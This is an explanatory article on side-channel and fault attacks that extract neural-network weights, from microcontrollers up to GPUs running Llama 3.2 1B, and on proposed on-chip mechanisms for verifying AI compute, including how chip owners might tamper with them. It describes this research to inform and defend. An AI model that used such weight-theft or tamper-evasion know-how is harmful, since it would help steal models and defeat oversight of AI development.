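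After 10 million injections, most of which were no use to an attacker, they selected settings that had worked and repeated them 100 times. The network gave a wrong answer in 21 percent of cases, the system failed in 32 percent and the attack didn't work in 47 percent. One kind of fault turned values such as −1.5 into 2,046, which swamped the rest of the calculation. The attacker couldn't choose the wrong answer, and a device that fails more often than it misclassifies might alert its owner. The rates may also vary with conditions. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that they shifted noticeably when the stick overheated and slowed itself down.

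Models for the stick go through OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for preparing networks for small devices. It can store each weight in 8 bits, which leaves an attacker only 256 values to try. Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, tested what this means for GoogleNet v1, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. They simulated the emissions instead of measuring a device. In their simulation, each bit of a product contributed a different amount to the signal, and the result depended on how well the attacker understood those differences:

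| Simulated chip and attacker | Weights exactly right | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bits leak almost equally, attacker assumes they are equal | 80.7% | 61.36% |
| Bits leak unequally, attacker assumes they are equal | 33.5% | 0.10% |
| Bits leak unequally, attacker has profiled the chip | 46.7% | 59.29% |

The original network's accuracy was 62.36 percent, so a copy can work well with fewer than half its weights exactly right if the errors are small. The copy that scored 0.10 percent was no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories. Its weights weren't much worse than those in the last row, so the difference probably came from its biases, which were off by about 26,000 on average. The profiling attacker got every bias right.

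Jap and colleagues expect the 0.10 percent case to be rare in practice. But they simulated one multiplication at a time, and a real accelerator performs many at once. Their results show how much error a stolen network can tolerate, but they don't show how easily someone could steal one from an Intel stick.

### Hiding the activation function

Bhasin also worked on a defence against the timing part of the CSI NN attack. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), Breier, Jap and colleagues added a random pause to each activation function on an ARM Cortex-M4. ReLU's average time rose from 0.02 to 6.3 milliseconds, close to the new averages for sigmoid and tanh. A standard statistical test comparing 5,000 runs on one fixed input with 5,000 on random inputs no longer detected a leak.

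That makes ReLU about 300 times slower, but a neuron spends most of its time on multiplications. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs in VGG-19, a large image network, the team estimated an overhead of 2.8 to 11 percent. By the same figures, the overhead would be much larger in small networks. A neuron with 20 inputs, like some of those in CSI NN, would take about 14 times as long.

The pauses were also insufficient, because they add noise to the timing differences without removing them. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) showed that a profiled attack can still tell the functions apart. Bhasin and Breier, who had helped design the countermeasure, co-wrote the paper.

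Their replacement makes the functions take equal time. It approximates the S-shaped curves with a ratio of two short polynomials, so the chip does the same arithmetic for every input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all took 88 clock cycles, or 108 in a version that also covers two newer functions. It ran faster than the standard maths library, although Batina and colleagues had warned in 2019 that constant timing might slow a network down substantially. The approximations remove only the timing leak. An attacker could still target the weights through the chip's emissions, which need a separate defence.

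### Do these attacks work on large models?

The largest network in CSI NN, the digit reader with four layers of 200 neurons, had about 279,000 weights. A language model with a billion weights is roughly 3,600 times as large. If the effort of recovering weights grew only in proportion to their number, attacking the larger model would take a lot of work but would not be obviously impossible, especially since one set of traces can be used to recover many weights.

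The bigger obstacle is that a microcontroller multiplies a few numbers at a time, while a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, multiplies thousands at once, and the signals from those multiplications mix. In 2019 Batina and colleagues expected their method to transfer directly to GPUs. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Batina's group, more cautiously described physical attacks on neural networks as "highly platform dependent".

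*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. Batina is a co-author, but Bhasin is not. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the signal of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* predicted the combined signal of all the threads sharing a weight.

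They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network by placing a probe close to the chip of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. They needed on the order of 100,000 traces, while an earlier attack on a GPU's general-purpose cores had needed millions. But they made the task easier by setting most inputs to zero, so that only one unknown weight affected each result. That isn't possible with a language model, because it converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication.

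Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU, from a metre away and through glass while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. Using two million traces of the signal, they ranked 5,106 candidate values for one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value came first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. This shows that the weights affect a signal that can be measured a metre away, but the test assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. Otherwise, the attacker might have to try up to 2^44 combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. They say that the long-range attack is "not yet practical" and that metal shielding would stop it.

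Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, who credits CSI NN as one of three papers that drew him into the field, doubts that anyone will extract a large model this way. In *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on ACM SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today, he argues that no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights. He considers full recovery too ambitious even for smaller image models and thinks attackers should aim for a copy that behaves like the original. Side channels could supply rough information, such as the signs of the weights or how many of them are zero, which the attacker could then use to train the copy. The GoogleNet simulation partly supports him, since a copy with many slightly wrong weights lost only about three percentage points of accuracy.

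Kraken doesn't contradict Rakin, because it also describes extracting every layer as an unsolved problem. It identifies LoRA weights as a more realistic target. LoRA is a common way of adapting a public model by training a small set of additional weights, so an attacker who already has the public model needs only those. For a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B, however, even a small LoRA usually has several hundred thousand weights, more than a thousand times the 288 that the Kraken team recovered.

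## What does the paper he co-authored on verifying AI development propose?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper that Bhasin co-authored, discusses functions that manufacturers could build into AI hardware, or add through its firmware, to report on how developers use it or to limit that use. It deals with cases where a chip's owner may be breaking the rules and an outsider wants proof of what the chip has been doing, whereas in CSI NN the outsider is trying to steal the owner's secret. The paper surveys what engineers could build, what might defeat it and which questions are still open, but presents no prototype or new experiments.

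The paper came from a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised in August 2024 for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Of the ten authors, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford, Gabriel Kulp of RAND and Oregon State University, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety are credited as equal contributors. Bhasin is eighth, but the last five names are in alphabetical order, so his position indicates little about how much he did. The paper has no breakdown of who wrote which part. The acknowledgements list ten workshop participants who couldn't join in the writing, which implies that the authors attended too, but there is no full attendance list. O'Gara and colleagues also had a ten-minute spotlight talk on 19 July 2025 at a technical AI governance workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. The programme doesn't include the speaker's name.

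Bhasin doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about AI risk or governance in his own name; a brief search of the web and the news found no talks, interviews or posts. The paper is a broad survey that presents the joint positions of its ten authors, so co-writing it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about a particular proposal.

### Why chips?

Developers can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies essential equipment. Oversight could also be narrow, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, typically using very large numbers of these chips.

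O'Gara and colleagues want verification partly because two countries that agree to a safety rule but suspect each other of cheating each have a reason to cheat first. Reliable evidence of compliance would weaken that reason. They also see a commercial benefit, since a government that can tell where chips are and how they are being used may have less need for broad export bans. They concede that a government might need extremely high confidence before it lifted existing bans.

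They give US Executive Order 14110 as an example of a rule that such hardware could support. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but was no longer in force when their paper came out, because a new order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The EU's AI Act still has a threshold, at 10^25 operations. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, found that the US, EU and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

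### The four mechanisms

*Verifiable training and inference* would give a regulator or auditor signed records of what a chip has computed while training or running a model. In its simplest form, a meter counts the chip's clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the total with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the record and that nobody has altered it. Today's AI chips have performance counters, but users can reset them, so the scheme would require meters outside the user's control and a protected place for the key.

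A regulator might also want to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as how many chips are used and how steadily they run. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when operators were cooperating. More ambitiously, a developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had left a dangerous dataset out of training, without revealing the model's weights. That would require a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator.

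The count from a single chip is of little use. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 during training. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days, and each chip's count would cover only a hundred-thousandth of the total. *Verifiable cluster configuration* would let an auditor see which chips were connected and check that the developer had reported all of them.

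The same mechanism could limit a cluster's size. One design permanently ties a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast connections inside it and only slow ones to anything outside. Another gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many others it may communicate with, which only a regulator or another trusted body could raise. Chips would have to detect unauthorised changes and, ideally, encrypt all the traffic between them. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the rest of the computer, but its direct links to other GPUs would probably need extra hardware. Chips in large clusters also fail fairly often, and replacing them is harder in a fixed pod. Developers are getting better at training one model across distant sites, which makes the size of any single cluster less informative.

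*Location verification* would let a regulator check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Indirect routes and processing use up some of the time, so the true distance is usually shorter.

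Suppose the server is in Singapore, where the chip's owner says the chip is. No part of mainland China is within 1,000 km of Singapore, so this one measurement rules out mainland China. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and the resulting limit of 1,500 km would still rule it out. But a reply after 25 milliseconds would give a limit of 2,500 km in fibre, which includes part of southern China. The regulator would then need measurements from other servers, each of which would limit the chip's location to a circle around that server. A slow reply might only mean that the network is congested. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst whenever the measurements can't rule out a restricted location, but they list false alarms as an unsolved problem.

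*Offline licensing* would stop a chip from working normally without permission. A licence is a signed digital file that allows a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in unmodifiable memory, confirms that the licence is new and meant for that device, and starts counting the computation it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another licence. A single regulator or several governments together could issue the licences. The chip would need a secure meter, permanent memory and a reliable way to throttle itself. Secure boot already relies on a similar signature check, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

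### When the chip's owner is the adversary

All four mechanisms depend on the chip to keep a key secret and carry out its instructions correctly, even though it sits in a building owned by the party being checked. Side-channel attacks can reveal the key, and fault attacks can corrupt the computation. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has traditionally protected users from other people. Here the user might be the attacker, with physical access to the chip for years. Evading an agreement could bring an economic or military advantage, so a company or government might spend heavily to do so.

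Existing protections don't transfer easily to this setting. Most research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps intruders out must also let heat escape. Trusted execution environments are already sold, but their designers did not plan for owners who might attack them unsupervised. The paper proposes retesting these components under the new assumptions. It suggests starting with FPGAs, the subject of Bhasin's doctorate, if chip designers won't cooperate.

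One promising defence is an enclosure with a fine mesh of sensors that detects a breach and erases the keys. Another defence derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key even when the power is off. Such systems would have to be extremely reliable. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day.

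Judging whether a defence is good enough takes people with Bhasin's training, who measure how much time, equipment and data an attack takes. The failure of the random-pause countermeasure he helped design showed that passing a standard test isn't enough. The paper cites CSI NN as an example of learning-based attacks that defeat established defences, but the attacks in CSI NN were on unprotected chips and mostly used ordinary statistics. His work with Picek on profiled attacks would have been a better example.

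### Privacy, cost and the option to decline

O'Gara and colleagues warn that chips that report to a regulator could also help a government watch its citizens or control what they compute. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for listening to calls. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. They also worry that leaks could speed up the race that verification is supposed to slow, because developers would learn of their rivals' breakthroughs. Even if a monitoring agency never abused its powers, its access to sensitive information would make it a target for attackers.

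Some of the paper's proposed remedies are technical. Chips could disclose only specific facts, with the owner's knowledge and consent, or enforce agreed rules locally without sending data to anyone. Updates to a mechanism could require approval from several countries. Publishing the designs would let developers check what the mechanisms do, though chipmakers might worry about revealing trade secrets. The paper proposes exempting gaming GPUs and most other hardware, and raises the possibility of monitoring only where there is a risk of catastrophe or a threat to national security. It also calls for legal limits, judicial review and a reassessment at least once a year.

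The paper gives no figure for the total cost. It suggests the extra parts might add only a small percentage to the price of an already expensive chip, but research, testing and disruption would cost money too. Sealed enclosures would make repairs harder, and some developers keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, where a location server can't reach them. Delay is also a problem because manufacturers are producing ever more chips without any of these functions, so the authors prefer methods that can be added to existing hardware over ones that require a new chip design.

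Because hardware takes years to reach the market, they argue that researchers should prepare tools that governments and developers "can choose to use (or not use) in the future". They don't ask governments to adopt all of this now, but they do assume that society needs some way to control access to large-scale AI computing. An option built into every chip also carries a risk, because a later government could use it for purposes that its designers would have rejected.

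Ansari thinks the political objections are harder to answer than O'Gara and colleagues' list of safeguards might suggest. If one country can disable chips remotely, every country that imports them becomes dependent on it. Sharing that power among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

### How soon could the mechanisms work?

In July 2025, two months after the paper appeared, an Oxford-led group was more optimistic about verification but more sceptical of new functions on chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They assumed that training across many small data centres would become practical.

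They doubted that new on-chip mechanisms could be ready in time. Designing one might require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and it would then take several years for enough new chips to enter use. A rival state would also want proof that the new circuit had no hidden purpose, but the available methods of completely inspecting an advanced chip would destroy it.

Harack and colleagues therefore favour using existing security features on some AI chips, along with separate devices elsewhere in the data centre. A device on the network could record a *cryptographic commitment* to the data passing through, which is a short code tied to the data that doesn't reveal it. Inspectors could later check the real data against the code in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Simple devices might take only months to develop, though the group had not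 settled how much it would cost to install them at scale. The proposal fits O'Gara and colleagues' definition of a hardware-enabled mechanism, which includes network cards and switches. It doesn't remove the tampering problem, since it relies on inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware.

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. These are the ratings closest to the four proposals:

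| Proposal | Closest match in Ansari's review | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Limits on connections, built into chips | Speculative |
| Location verification | Timing replies, using software | Near-term |
| Offline licensing | Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

Of the 20 mechanisms, the ones an international treaty would need most were the least mature. For now, regulators can mainly use cloud billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspection. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chip manufacturing might no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require it.

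Ansari also argues that the mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof. For companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to be more expensive than complying. For states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency approaches nuclear material. This standard is easier to meet, but it only works if inspectors get access and the cheater cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues also consider openly hostile parties, who don't mind being discovered, and tamper evidence would do little to stop them.

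### Location checks in the US Congress

Location verification is the most mature of the four, and the one that US lawmakers have taken up, out of concern about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The mechanism would have to help detect illegal diversion, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead of a signal from the chip. Rehman, who writes as a non-specialist, objects that smugglers could prepare for inspections unless the inspections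 were random or came at very short notice.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, questioned whether chip tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Developers' demonstration of the timing method on H100s, reported in Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), also supports Foster's claim, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for millions of chips.

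Another objection is that the checks could weaken the chips they are meant to protect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location functions would give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy counterpart of the group that ran the 2024 workshop, replies that timing checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips. Much of the risk depends on the design, and a signed reply from a security feature already on the chip probably adds less risk than new circuitry or a remote off switch.

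Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. On 18 November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the Act in the final bill, and Rehman expected the text in December.
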